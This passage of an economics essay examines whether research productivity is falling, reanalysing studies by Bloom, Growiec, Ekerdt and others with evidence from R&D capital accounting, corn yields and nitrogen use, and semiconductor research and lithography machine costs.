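Growiec and colleagues propose that the result of Bloom and colleagues arose because the capital needed to find ideas became scarce, rather than the ideas themselves. They recommend subsidizing advanced research equipment, but not necessarily hiring more researchers.

This conclusion is surprising, because the paper's table shows research capital growing by 3.394% a year and research labour by 2.099%. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, an earlier version of the paper by Growiec and colleagues, based the claim partly on the two stocks having grown at similar rates, although it printed the same figures. The later version more carefully says that capital lagged in effective terms, which adjust for changes in the productivity of each unit. In the two preferred specifications, the productivity of capital falls on average by 1.6% or 1.3%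 a year, so effective capital grows by about 2% a year, compared with 3.2% for effective labour.

That fall in the productivity of capital is inferred, mostly from relative payments and the estimate of σ, rather than observed. A rough calculation from the published averages can show this. Capital grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than labour, while researchers' wages rose by 0.85% a year. If the cost of capital had no trend, payments to capital rose by about 0.4% a year relative to payments to labour.

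If capital and labour are complements, capital's share should have fallen as capital became more plentiful relative to labour. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.79, the spending equation balances only if effective capital grew about 1.6 percentage points a year more slowly than effective labour, which is close to what Growiec and colleagues estimate. But at σ = 2, the same payments would imply that effective capital grew 0.8 points a year faster than effective labour, and there would be no shortage of capital.

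The calculated cost of capital is also a weak point. It includes an interest rate and a depreciation rate but makes no allowance for equipment becoming cheaper relative to other goods. If relative equipment prices had actually fallen by 2% a year, payments to capital would have fallen relative to payments to labour by about 1.6% a year. With σ still at 0.79, effective capital would then have grown about 6 percentage points a year faster than effective labour, making capital abundant rather than scarce.

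### Two measures of output

The effect of counting capital can also be separated from the effect of measuring output in patents, without estimating σ at all. The calculation below takes its growth rates from Growiec and colleagues, but it does not appear in their paper. It assumes the Cobb-Douglas form with λ = 1 and κ = 1/3, so the combined research input grows by

1/3 × 3.394 + 2/3 × 2.099 = 2.53% a year

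Subtracting this from the growth of output gives the growth of idea TFP:

| Measure of research output | Growth of output | Growth of idea TFP, labour only | Growth of idea TFP, labour and capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent applications | 3.21% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Applications relative to patents in force | 0.78% | −1.3% | −1.75% |

Counting research capital as an input lowers the growth of idea TFP by about 0.4 percentage points a year on either measure of output, as expected when capital grows faster than labour. Switching between the two measures changes the growth rate by 2.4 percentage points. Over fifty years, idea TFP would rise by about 40% if output is measured by patent applications, and fall by nearly 60% if it is measured by applications relative to patents in force.

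The capital share would have to be above 0.86 for idea TFP to fall on the count of applications. On the relative measure it falls whatever the share. The disagreement with Bloom and colleagues therefore owes much more to the choice of output than to the inclusion of capital. (The period is slightly uncertain. The growth rates carry the dates 1968–2019 in the 2023 paper and 1968–2014 in the earlier version, but are otherwise identical.)

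The two rows of the table describe the same history and differ only by the growth of patents in force, which was 2.41% a year. If we treat patents in force as the level of technology A, and assume that its growth explains the whole trend in idea TFP, then φ is about 0.3 and β about 0.7. Past patents helped researchers produce more new ones, but not enough to keep the stock growing at a constant percentage rate with constant research. Growiec and colleagues accept this, and write that exponential growth in ideas has become harder to maintain, which is what Bloom and colleagues meant by ideas getting harder to find.

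The right measure depends on how much each patent contributes to technology. If each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, the number of new patents already measures percentage growth, and we should not divide it by the existing stock. Bloom and colleagues note that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit this view, because both patenting and growth were fairly steady. Since then, patenting has increased without an increase in TFP growth. Either the typical patent now contributes less, or something else is holding back TFP growth.

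Growiec and colleagues also repeated their estimation with TFP growth as the output, using John Fernald's series, which corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. They again estimated that people and capital are complements, with σ at about 0.6 in the better-fitting versions. But the productivity of research labour now fell by 2.5% a year and that of research capital by about 3%. They acknowledge that the fall for labour agrees with Bloom and colleagues' findings, and suggest that bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy may be delaying the use of new technology.

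The size of these declines is not very informative because of how the data were transformed. The estimates use the logarithm of one plus the growth rate, since a negative growth rate has no logarithm. A slowdown in TFP growth from 2% to 1% then appears as a change from 1.02 to 1.01, a drop of about 1%, although research output has halved. Output measured this way hardly changes in fifty years, so the estimated productivities have to fall at roughly the rate at which inputs grow, and they do. The test confirms that research inputs rose without faster TFP growth, which the simpler calculation had already shown.

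### What the capital series contains

In their introduction, Growiec and colleagues describe research capital as the things researchers work with, from computers to the Very Large Telescope. But their series accumulates research investment figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. Those accounts count the research itself as the investment, not the things researchers use to do it.

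The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) once treated R&D spending as a current expense, like electricity, and left it out of GDP. BEA now counts the spending as investment, as its *Research and Development Satellite Account Technical Document* (2025) explains. The 2024 edition defines R&D as creative and systematic work undertaken to increase the stock of knowledge. International accounting standards take the same approach. *Productivity Measurement, R&D Assets and Mark-ups in OECD Countries* describes the result of R&D investment as knowledge assets and lists machinery, equipment and structures separately.

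This capital stock is built from research spending, which includes researchers' pay. A physicist's work in 1990 counts as research labour, and her salary for that year also counts as research investment. At 15% annual depreciation, about a fifth of that salary is still in the stock ten years later, even if she never bought any equipment.

The growth rates fit this reading. A stock that accumulates spending should in the long run grow about as fast as the spending does, and here capital grew by 3.394% a year and real research spending by 3.319%. In a hypothetical institute with a constant staff of theorists and no equipment, real spending would still rise with their pay. At the wage growth that Growiec and colleagues report, its "capital" would grow 0.85 points a year faster than its staff. That is about two thirds of the gap between capital and labour in their table. (The exact amount depends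 on the price index, since one based on the cost of doing research would remove some of the wage growth.)

Bloom and colleagues use largely the same research spending as Growiec and colleagues. Bloom and colleagues divide it by a wage and call the result effective researchers, while Growiec and colleagues accumulate it over time and call the result research capital.

The capital stock is closer to a measure of accumulated knowledge, valued at what it cost to produce, than to a stock of research equipment. If a scarcity of this capital holds back new ideas, the remedy might be more research of any kind, including more researchers. Growiec and colleagues blur this distinction when they discuss depreciation. They justify the high rate by the large share of short-lived equipment in R&D, but they also cite an argument that private R&D loses value quickly because firms copy one another. Copying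 can make knowledge less valuable to the firm that paid for it, but it doesn't wear out equipment.

They found that the choice of a fixed depreciation rate makes little difference to the growth of the series. But *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, concludes that R&D must have depreciated at a rising rate. If that is true of the whole economy, the effective stock has grown more slowly than the fixed-rate series suggests.

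A true equipment series could change the recalculation in either direction. If equipment had grown only as fast as staff, counting it would make no difference. If it had grown by more than about 5.4% a year, idea TFP would be falling even using the count of patent applications, again with κ = 1/3. Some kinds of equipment have quite possibly grown that fast, since the price of computing has fallen so far.

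### Non-labour inputs and the credit for growth

Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, found that the non-labour inputs to American research have grown much faster than the research workforce. He applied a standard growth decomposition to the idea production function and attributed at least 77% of idea growth since the early 1960s to the growth of these inputs.

In a Cobb-Douglas decomposition, non-labour inputs contribute κ · g_K to the growth of research input and labour contributes (1−κ) · g_L. If labour accounts for at most 23% of that growth, the non-labour contribution must be at least 3.3 times as large. Non-labour inputs must then have grown at least 3.3 times as fast as the workforce if κ = 0.5, and at least 6.7 times as fast if κ = 1/3.

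With the growth rates from Growiec and colleagues and κ = 1/3, capital accounts for 45% of the growth in combined input, much less than Ekerdt's 77%. Reaching 77% with the same growth rates would require a capital share of about two thirds. So Ekerdt's result depends on non-labour inputs growing faster, having a larger weight, or both.

Non-labour inputs can account for a large share even if research did not become more important in the economy. Ekerdt shows that a similar pattern would appear on the balanced growth path of a standard model, where the share of resources going to research is constant. In a simple version, the workforce grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2%, and research always takes the same fraction of workers and of output. Research staff then grow by 1% a year, while research equipment grows by 3%, the same rate as output. With κ = 1/3, equipment contributes 1 percentage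 point to the growth of research input and staff contribute 0.67, so the decomposition attributes 60% of that growth to equipment.

But in this economy equipment grows faster than staff only because technology makes the economy richer. If the workforce stopped growing, technological progress would slow, purchases of equipment would slow with it, and growth would eventually fall to zero. The 60% therefore depends on people too. Solow's and Jones's ways of crediting machines in the wider economy differ in the same way. Ekerdt's 77% measures the direct contribution of non-labour inputs, but not how much of their growth resulted from earlier research.

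Ekerdt also estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, and his results suggest that they are complements. He shows that when complementary inputs keep growing at different rates, idea growth slows, as it would in the invented field where research input ended up growing only as fast as labour. TFP growth could therefore slow even if ideas became no harder to find at a given level of effective input.

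Both papers find complementarity, but they disagree about which input is holding research back. Ekerdt argues that non-labour inputs have grown fast enough to make people the bottleneck, so the natural remedy is more researchers. Growiec and colleagues think that effective capital has lagged, and they favour buying more equipment. The size of σ cannot settle the disagreement, because a value below one is consistent with a shortage of either input. Settling it requires a reliable estimate of how fast each input grew in effective terms, which is where the evidence is weakest.

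### From research to ideas, and from ideas to growth

All the estimates that use TFP combine two relationships, one between research and ideas and the other between ideas and firms' productivity. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) study each separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, using patents to measure ideas. They linked patents to Census Bureau records of all private US employers from 1977 to 2021. In these data, growth in sales per worker was roughly flat while research inputs tripled, much as in the aggregate figures of Bloom and colleagues.

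The number of patents per real dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017, but it fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier studies had relied on. Within a given firm, a 1% increase in R&D spending was associated with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by the end. Fort and colleagues do not claim that these estimates are causal.

Their measure divides the number of new patents by research spending. It does not compare new patents with the existing stock, so it can rise even if β is well above zero, as in the figures of Growiec and colleagues. A rise is evidence against the idea that research produces fewer inventions per dollar than it used to, but not against the idea that constant percentage growth requires ever more research.

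The link from patents to growth is more informative about TFP. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken over four decades, as it should have if the typical patent had become much less valuable. Instead, the growth that could not be predicted from firms' own patents declined, and it was relatively low after 2002.

Something outside research appears to have lowered measured progress and made research look less productive than it was, which is the reverse of the fertilizer problem. But Fort and colleagues mention another possibility, that firms now gain less from ideas developed by other firms. Part of the slowdown would then come from research, but comparing each firm's growth with its own patents would not detect it.

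## Crop yields: plant breeding, fertilizer and farm practice

Crop yields are easier to measure than TFP, and farmers have recorded them for a long time. Bloom and colleagues took average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on US farms, smoothed them, and used their growth over the following five years as the output of research. They measured the input as total public and private research spending on each crop, converted into effective researchers.

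The agricultural literature divides crop research into five kinds: breeding and genetic modification, crop protection, mechanization, farm management, and post-harvest work. The narrow count covers only the first of these and the broad count the first two. The results for 1969–2009 are:

| Crop | Effort, narrow | Productivity, narrow | Effort, broad | Productivity, broad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
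| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2.0-fold | down 3.8-fold |

Dividing the fall in productivity by the rise in effort gives the change in yield growth. For corn this is 52/23, or about 2.3, so corn yields were growing less than half as fast at the end as at the start. Growth in wheat yields roughly halved. Soybean yields were growing about a quarter faster by the end, and cotton yields almost three times as fast, which is why cotton productivity rises on the broad count. These figures don't show whether research caused the acceleration in cotton.

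The yields reflect all five kinds of research, as well as the inputs farmers choose. For example, if a study of farm management leads farmers to time their fertilizer better, measured output rises, but neither count of effort includes the study.

### Growing old and new hybrids side by side

Agronomists can isolate the effect of breeding by planting old seed again. Don Duvick, of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, popularized this method, the era study. The experimenter plants varieties from different decades at the same site in the same year, with the same spacing, fertilizer and weed control (NCCC170, *Estimating Genetic Gain*, 2023). Any difference in yield must then come from the seed. The slope of yield against year of release is the genetic gain, and dividing it by the yearly gain on farms gives breeding's share. In such trials by Duvick and by Russell, with Corn Belt varieties from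 the 1920s to the 1980s, genetics accounted for 40% to 60% of the improvement, according to Tollenaar and Lee.

The share attributed to plant breeding depends on how the experimenter treats the plots. In *Simultaneous gains in grain yield and nitrogen efficiency*, Mueller, Messina and Vyn (2019) spent two seasons in Indiana growing seven hybrids that a single company had released between 1946 and 2015. They gave some plots no nitrogen fertilizer and others 220 kilograms per hectare. Yields rose by 120 kilograms per hectare for each later year of release on the fertilized plots, but by only 50 on the unfertilized ones.

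Those gains equal about 1.9 and 0.8 bushels per acre. Purdue Extension's figure for the yearly gain on farms since the mid-1950s is also 1.9. Breeding therefore appears to account for the whole gain on farms if we use the fertilized plots, but only about 40% if we use the unfertilized ones. (Experimental plots often yield more than farms, so the match with 1.9 is partly luck.) In the invented example of seed and fertilizer, the new seed's credit similarly depended on whether we added it first or last.

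Between 1946 and 2015, breeding added about 8.3 tonnes per hectare with fertilizer and 3.5 without. The other 4.8 tonnes required both the new seed and the nitrogen, and there is no obvious way to divide them between breeding and fertilizer. The gain was larger with fertilizer partly because the newer hybrids use nitrogen better. The 2015 hybrid took up 192 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, against 160 for the 1946 hybrid, and produced nearly 50% more grain from each kilogram it took up.

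### Planting density

Farmers have also planted corn more densely over time. *Maize Plant Resilience to N Stress and Post-silking N Capacity Changes* (Mueller and Vyn, 2016), a review of 86 field experiments, found an average of 5.0 plants per square metre in studies of varieties released up to 1990 and 7.3 in studies of later ones. The Indiana trial used a modern density, 7.85, for every hybrid. If the 1946 hybrid yields poorly at that density, part of the gain the trial attributes to breeding is tolerance of crowding, which farmers in 1946 did not need.

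One remedy is to plant each hybrid at two densities, today's and the one that was usual when the hybrid came out. NCCC170 gives 35,000 seeds per acre as an example of today's density and 20,000 or 25,000 as examples of older ones. The difference in yield between an old hybrid at its old density and a new hybrid at today's density is the joint effect of hybrid and density.

It is unclear how much of this effect is an interaction. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which modern hybrids had a larger advantage over old ones at high density, and several that found no such pattern. Chen and Vyn (2017), in *Post-silking Factor Consequences for N Efficiency Changes Over 38 Years*, grew eight hybrids dating from 1967 to 2005 at two nitrogen rates and three densities. They found no significant interactions among hybrid, nitrogen and density, but they measured late-season growth and nitrogen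 uptake rather than yield.

Assefa, Carter and colleagues (2018) had far more data, from trials of hybrids at different seeding rates across North America between 1987 and 2016. They concluded that both optimal plant density and yield per plant contributed to the yield gain. The optimal density is the one at which a given hybrid yields most, so a rise in it is at least partly a change in the plant. But farmers benefit from that rise only if they sow more seed.

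### Decomposing farm records

Rizzo and colleagues, who put breeding's share at 13%, used 41,147 yearly records from irrigated farm fields rather than data from experimental plots. The fields were in three Nebraska districts where farmers must report their yields and nitrogen use. To find the effect of weather, they ran a crop model with each year's actual weather while keeping the hybrid and farm practices fixed. They then asked 268 farmers how their practices had changed between 2005 and 2018, and multiplied each change by a yield response from published field studies.

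The 24 kilograms per hectare that remained for breeding equal a yield gain of 0.17% a year. Gains in era trials under favourable conditions have been 0.60% to 0.83% a year, or 81 to 107 kilograms per hectare. Several differences between the methods help explain the gap.

Weather accounts for nearly half of the Nebraska gain. Cooler temperatures lengthened the grain-filling period. This does not affect an era trial, because all the hybrids in it grow in the same season. Excluding weather from the total raises breeding's share from 13% to 25%.

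Rizzo and colleagues also credit farm practice with 28 kilograms a year from denser planting. If we credited all of that to breeding instead, because only modern hybrids tolerate the crowding, breeding would get 52 kilograms a year, or 54% of the gain excluding weather. That share is within the range from Duvick's and Russell's trials, but the gain in kilograms is still well below that in the era trials.

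Part of the remaining gap may come from the period studied. Rizzo and colleagues point out that two of the era studies include the caveat that their data could show a much smaller gain, or none, for hybrids from the last 20 years of their series. Nebraska's farmers were buying hybrids from roughly those years, and their yields were already near the maximum that the crop model allows.

Rizzo and colleagues add that breeders selected the old hybrids for the climate, soils and farming of their time. They are at a disadvantage under present conditions even when the experimenter controls pests and disease, so the trials may overstate genetic progress.

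There is an opposing criticism of studies that find a small genetic contribution. Messina and colleagues tested drought-tolerant hybrids under different densities and degrees of water stress, and found that they outperformed a control. They argue, in a 2022 paper that Science Societies summarizes, that other recent studies did not account properly for the contribution of hybrids. They recommend combining experiments with farm data, which seems right, since only the experiments hold farm practice constant and only the farm data show what farmers actually gained. (Messina has worked for Corteva, a seed company, so he is not a disinterested judge.)

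### Removing the contribution of nitrogen

As shown earlier, whatever breeding's average share of progress, the measured trend in breeders' productivity is wrong only if the share from other sources changed, and nitrogen's share almost certainly did.

American farmers greatly increased their use of nitrogen on corn in the 1960s and 1970s. The amount per fertilized acre was 140% higher in 1985 than in 1964, according to the US Department of Agriculture bulletin *Fertilizer Use and Price Statistics, 1960-85* (Vroomen 1987). It has nearly leveled off since the 1980s. Using the department's survey data, farmdoc daily (2025) estimated a trend value of 151.8 pounds per acre for 2024, 10.8% above the 2002 level. In 2018, farmers applied nitrogen to 98% of the corn area, at 149 pounds per acre (USDA NASS 2019), so few unfertilized fields remain.

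The following calculation is only a rough one, but it shows how much this matters. If the rate in 1985 was the same as in 2002, the rate in 1964 was 137/2.4, or about 57 pounds. The yearly increases were then

1964–1985: (137 − 57) / 21 = 3.8 pounds per acre

2002–2024: (151.8 − 137) / 22 = 0.67 pounds per acre

Rizzo and colleagues estimate that 33 extra kilograms of nitrogen per hectare raised yields by 50 kilograms a year for 14 years, or 700 kilograms in all. That is 21 kilograms of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, or 0.38 bushels per pound. At this response, extra nitrogen added 1.44 bushels a year in the early period and 0.25 in the later one. If farm yields rose by 1.9 bushels a year throughout, nitrogen's share of the gain fell from 76% to 13%.

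To remove it, we multiply each period's measured growth by the share that did not come from nitrogen. The fall in research productivity then becomes

measured fall × (1 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.13) = measured fall × 0.28

The table applies this to the corn figures of Bloom and colleagues, assuming that the early and later rates are typical of the beginning and end of the period they studied. The middle row shows the result if the response is half that in Nebraska.

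| Yield response to nitrogen | Fall in productivity, narrow count | Fall in productivity, broad count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored, as in the original | 52-fold | 12-fold |
| 0.19 bushels per pound | 35-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.38 bushels per pound | 15-fold | 3.3-fold |

Removing nitrogen's contribution makes the decline in research productivity smaller because fertilizer inflated measured progress mainly at the start of the period. At the full Nebraska response, yield growth from everything except nitrogen rises by more than half between 1969 and 2009. Research productivity still falls because research effort grew much faster.

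The yield response to nitrogen in the 1960s and 1970s could have been lower or higher than 0.38 bushels per pound. Older hybrids made poorer use of nitrogen, but farmers were applying so little in 1964 that an extra pound may have raised yields more than it does now. The calculation is also very sensitive to the response at high values. At about 0.46, the decline on the broad count disappears, and at 0.5, nitrogen would explain the entire early gain.

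Era trials make that extreme implausible, since they show steady genetic improvement in those years. They also offer a second way to do the calculation that needs no estimate of the nitrogen response. In the Indiana trial, averaged over all the fertilizer treatments, yields rose in a nearly straight line with year of release, by 0.10 tonnes per hectare a year and 89% in total. The trend line gives about 10 tonnes for a 1969 hybrid and 14 for a 2009 hybrid, so the same yearly gain is 1.0% of yield at the start and 0.7% at the end. Breeders' output in percentage terms therefore fell by a factor of 1.4. Combined with the growth in research effort that Bloom and colleagues report, this means research productivity fell 32-fold on the narrow count of effort and 7.4-fold on the broad one.

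These figures are close to the middle row of the table. Seven hybrids are too few to show whether progress slowed towards the end. If it did, as some of the other trials suggest, breeders' productivity fell more steeply than these figures imply. On this evidence, breeders' productivity did fall, but fertilizer made the fall look about one and a half times as large as it was.

### Resistant weeds and the size of an idea

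Guzey, Rischel and colleagues raise a different attribution problem in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Weeds and pests evolve resistance to the chemicals farmers use against them, so yields would fall if research stopped. If every herbicide worked for ten years and chemists developed a new one every ten years, their productivity would be constant and their work valuable, but yields would never rise. Guzey and colleagues suggest that weeds adapted after the easy gains of the 1960s and 1970s, and that much later research went into maintaining yields.

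If resistance has grown worse, the measured decline in research productivity is too steep. The broad count makes this problem more visible because it includes spending on crop protection, while yields are measured after losses to resistance.

But resistance seems unlikely to explain the whole decline. If research was raising corn yields by 2% a year in 1969, with no loss to resistance, then the 5.3-fold rise in effort on the broad count would have had it adding 10.6% a year by 2009 at constant productivity. Actual growth had fallen to about 0.9%. For resistance to explain the gap, weeds and pests would have had to destroy nearly 10% of the yield every year, on top of the previous year's losses. Resistance could still account for a modest part of the decline, but nobody in this exchange estimates how much.

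Guzey and colleagues also object to measuring ideas as percentage improvements. Yields of all four crops grew by a roughly constant number of bushels or pounds a year, not by a constant percentage. In their invented example, the number of wheat researchers stays the same for forty years while yield growth slows from 3% to 2% a year. Measured in percentages, research productivity falls by a third. But the yield has risen so much that farmers now gain 5.4 bushels a year instead of 3, so measured in bushels, productivity rises by 80%. The bushel might be the better unit if, for example, higher-yielding wheat attracted more pests, so that each new idea added the same amount of grain however high the yield already was.

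Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that linear growth strengthens their case. If research must grow exponentially to keep yields rising linearly, then exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve. That is a good answer to the point about units, but it does not address resistance. For corn, changing the unit would in any case affect only the size of the decline. If farmers had gained the same number of bushels each year, research productivity measured in bushels would have fallen by the same factor as research effort rose, 23-fold on the narrow count and 5.3-fold on the broad one.

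## Computer chips: researchers, lithography machines and factories

Unlike crop yields, the number of transistors on a processor really has grown exponentially. It has doubled about every two years since 1971, a regularity known as Moore's Law, and Bloom and colleagues treat this as a constant flow of ideas worth 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. (If Moore's Law has slowed down recently, the fall is steeper.)

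The unit of measurement matters even more for chips than for wheat. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each idea added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen 64,197-fold. But a percentage is the more natural unit, because a method of making features 1% smaller shrinks every transistor on a chip, whether the chip has about 2,300, like Intel's first microprocessor, or many more.

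### Whose research counts

Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers from around the world, and converted the total into effective researchers. They used patents to estimate how much of the spending was relevant, because many of these firms also work on other things.

The narrow version multiplies each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The broad version counts all research spending by specialist chip firms and applies the patent share only to conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. Some versions also halve the spending of conglomerates and of newer firms that focus on memory chips or chips for cars and televisions.

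| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, with halving | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Broad, with halving | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% |

The last two rows mostly reflect how small Intel was at the start. The company was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research, so it could draw on ideas that other firms had paid for. The narrow version has its own weakness, because patent shares may not match spending. If a semiconductor patent takes far more research than a software patent, Intel was still spending much more than 8% of its budget on better transistors.

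The blog Nintil re-analysed the data with a different boundary. It counted only the equipment suppliers and TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Their effective research rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil takes this to agree with the narrow estimate, but that estimate covers 43 years and this one covers 20. The yearly rate is about 10.5%, more than twice the narrow one. (TSMC was also a young firm in 1995, so some of this may be Intel's problem again.)

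Guzey and colleagues show how the decline might disappear. They halve the narrow figure of 8 because semiconductor research now also serves solar cells and sensors. They then divide by four because the best engineers may have moved to software, and halve the result again because large, old firms are slow to use good ideas. Half as many researchers would then be enough to keep Moore's Law going. They don't believe this, and offer it only to show that the estimate is fragile.

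The last adjustment doesn't belong in the calculation, because a firm that has become bureaucratic really is less productive at research, even if ideas are no harder to find. The objection about talent is more serious. Dividing spending by a wage corrects for talent only if pay follows ability, and in 1956 the best-paid researcher at Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory, Shockley himself, earned only five times as much as the worst-paid. In a reply that Guzey and colleagues print, Bloom and his co-authors ask whether anyone believes that the number of constant-quality researchers working on Moore's Law was the same in 1975 and 2005. That is a fair question, but it supports only the direction of the trend, not its size.

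### What lithography machines do

All these versions leave out most of what chip firms pay for machinery. The most expensive machines are usually those for lithography, the step that prints the pattern of a circuit onto silicon. A lithography machine projects light from a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Chemicals then wash away part of the film, other machines etch or coat the silicon underneath, and the whole process starts again for the next layer. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly

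smallest feature = k₁ · wavelength / NA

Here NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. With k₁ = 0.3, a machine with 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35 can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which reduces the feature size to 12 nanometres at an NA of 0.33 and 7 nanometres at an NA of 0.55.

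Shorter wavelengths and wider optics are both expensive. Air and glass absorb EUV light, for example, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The accounts of the Dutch manufacturer ASML (2025) give the number of machines sold and the revenue from each type, from which we can calculate an average:

| Type of machine | Wavelength | Sold in 2025 | Average revenue |
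| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-line | 365 nm | 54 | €5.7 million |
| KrF | 248 nm | 78 | €12.8 million |
| ArF dry | 193 nm | 16 | €26.7 million |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm, through water | 131 | €78.7 million |
| NXE (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 44 | €237 million |
| EXE (EUV, wider optics) | 13.5 nm | 4 | €289 million |

These are not list prices, and they include some used machines. The textbook chapter *Lithography Costs* reports that prices have risen by an average of 17% a year since the late 1970s, to more than $50 million for a leading machine. *Cost of ownership*, from an earlier edition, gives the same growth rate but a price close to $20 million, so the 17% is only approximate.

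A factory needs many lithography machines because it uses them for layer after layer, while most other tools are needed for only a few steps. Around 2000, Semiconductor Digest quoted a rule of thumb that lithography machines make up 20% of a factory's cost, and put the total cost at less than $2 billion. TSMC later expected to spend $20 billion on its factory for 3-nanometre chips.

### One machine in the accounts

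According to its *Financial performance*, ASML spent 14.4% of its sales on research in 2025. For an NXE machine sold that year for €237 million, that is about €34 million. Production and servicing took 47%, or €112 million, and administration took about €9 million. The remaining €82 million was operating profit. These are company-wide averages, so the true split for an NXE machine may be different. The method of Bloom and colleagues would count the €34 million as research, because ASML is one of the firms in their data.

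The chip firm records its €237 million as investment in a factory. It charges the cost to production gradually as the machine ages, and none of this appears as research. But engineers also need the machine to develop the next process. If the firm sets it aside for that work, American accounting rules treat the depreciation as a research expense, and the research count includes it. The count leaves out what engineers learn in ordinary production, when they adjust settings and track down defects on wafers the firm will sell.

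The amounts outside the count are large. In 2025 ASML's customers paid €24.5 billion for its machines, 5.2 times what ASML spent on research.

### Larger chips and more machinery

The number of transistors on a chip is their density multiplied by the chip's area, and firms can increase the area without making anything finer. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, covered about 12 square millimetres. A large Intel server processor of 2014 had about 5.6 billion transistors on roughly 660 square millimetres. The growth rates add up as follows:

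34% a year (transistors) = 25% (density) + 9% (area)

In this comparison, more than a quarter of the growth came from larger chips. The share is lower for ordinary desktop processors, which are smaller. Some of the growth from larger chips is still due to research. One defect can ruin a chip, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one, so large chips became affordable only after engineers had learned to prevent most defects.

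As with fertilizer, the trend in research productivity is wrong only if this share changed. In an extreme case, larger chips might have provided half the growth in 1971 and none in 2014. Growth from finer features would then have doubled, and research productivity would have fallen 9-fold.

Firms can also raise density somewhat by using more machinery on each wafer. According to Semiconductor Digest, a 1-megabit memory chip took about 10 exposures and a 256-megabit chip needed 27 mask layers. Firms can print one fine layer in several passes on an older machine. As with fertilizer, they could probably keep raising density for a few years by using more of the existing machines, without any new research.

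### Which way the omission runs

As with research capital in the US economy, the correction depends on whether machinery grew faster than research spending. With λ = 1 and a capital share of κ,

fall in idea TFP = 18 · exp[κ · (g_K − g_L) · 43]

where g_L is the 6.8% growth in effective researchers and 43 is the number of years. For a fair comparison, we should measure machinery relative to wages too. The wage data that Guzey and colleagues and Nintil quote from the original study show pay rising from $20,516 in 1976 to $92,898 in 2015, or 3.9% a year.

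A price rise of 17% a year is 15.7% with continuous compounding, and so 11.8% relative to wages. Another article in Semiconductor Digest implies a slower rise, slightly more than 12-fold in 20 years, or about 8.6% a year relative to wages. If we assume that the number of machines stayed the same and set κ at one third, the results are:

| Growth of machinery relative to wages | Fall in idea TFP |
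| --- | --- |
| 11.8% a year | 37-fold |
| 8.6% a year | 23-fold |
| 6.8% a year, the same as research | 18-fold |
| 4% a year | 12-fold |

The price of a machine is a poor guide to total spending on machines, though. Between 2024 and 2025, ASML's average revenue per lithography machine rose by 43%, from €51 million to €72 million. But customers bought fewer of the cheaper types, so the number sold fell from 418 to 327 and total revenue from these machines rose by only 12%. ASML's research spending rose by 9%.

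The ratio of research to sales is more informative over long periods. Chip History's *Pricing is a function of R&D requirements and market potential* gives 15% as a rule of thumb for equipment companies, and ASML's ratio for 2025 is almost the same. If the ratio has always been about 15%, purchases of machinery have grown at the same rate as equipment makers' research. Idea TFP would then have fallen close to 18-fold, unless equipment makers' research grew at a very different rate from chip firms' research.

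Factory costs suggest a slightly steeper fall. They rose tenfold over roughly two decades, which is between 7% and 8% a year relative to wages, although a modern factory may also process more wafers. These figures are too uncertain to justify a single estimate, but they fit a decline of between 18-fold and 25-fold better than a smaller one.

Computers, themselves a product of chip research, are a separate omission. Guzey and colleagues point out that the original study excluded gene sequencing because Moore's Law had contributed so much to it, although a modern chip factory could not exist without computers either. Suppose that 5% of chip research budgets went on computing, and that the price of computing fell by 30% a year while wages rose by 4%. Real research input would have grown 0.05 × 34 = 1.7 percentage points a year faster than the effective number of researchers. Over 43 years this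 would double the fall in idea TFP.

### Counting the same research twice

Adding the price of a machine to its maker's research spending counts some of the research twice, because the price has to cover the cost of that research. Chip History shows this with machines that use 248-nanometre light. Each manufacturer spent about $300 million on development, so it needed $2 billion in sales to keep that spending at 15% of revenue. If five manufacturers shared a market of 400 machines a year equally for five years, each would sell 400 machines and have to charge $5 million for each one, including $750,000 for research.

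We can remove this overlap by subtracting about 15% from the value of each purchase. If we also treat all of ASML's operating profit as a reward for earlier research, we have to subtract 49%. Even then, about half the price remains, and most of it pays for building and servicing machines. (Some of ASML's suppliers do research of their own, so the true overlap could be larger.)

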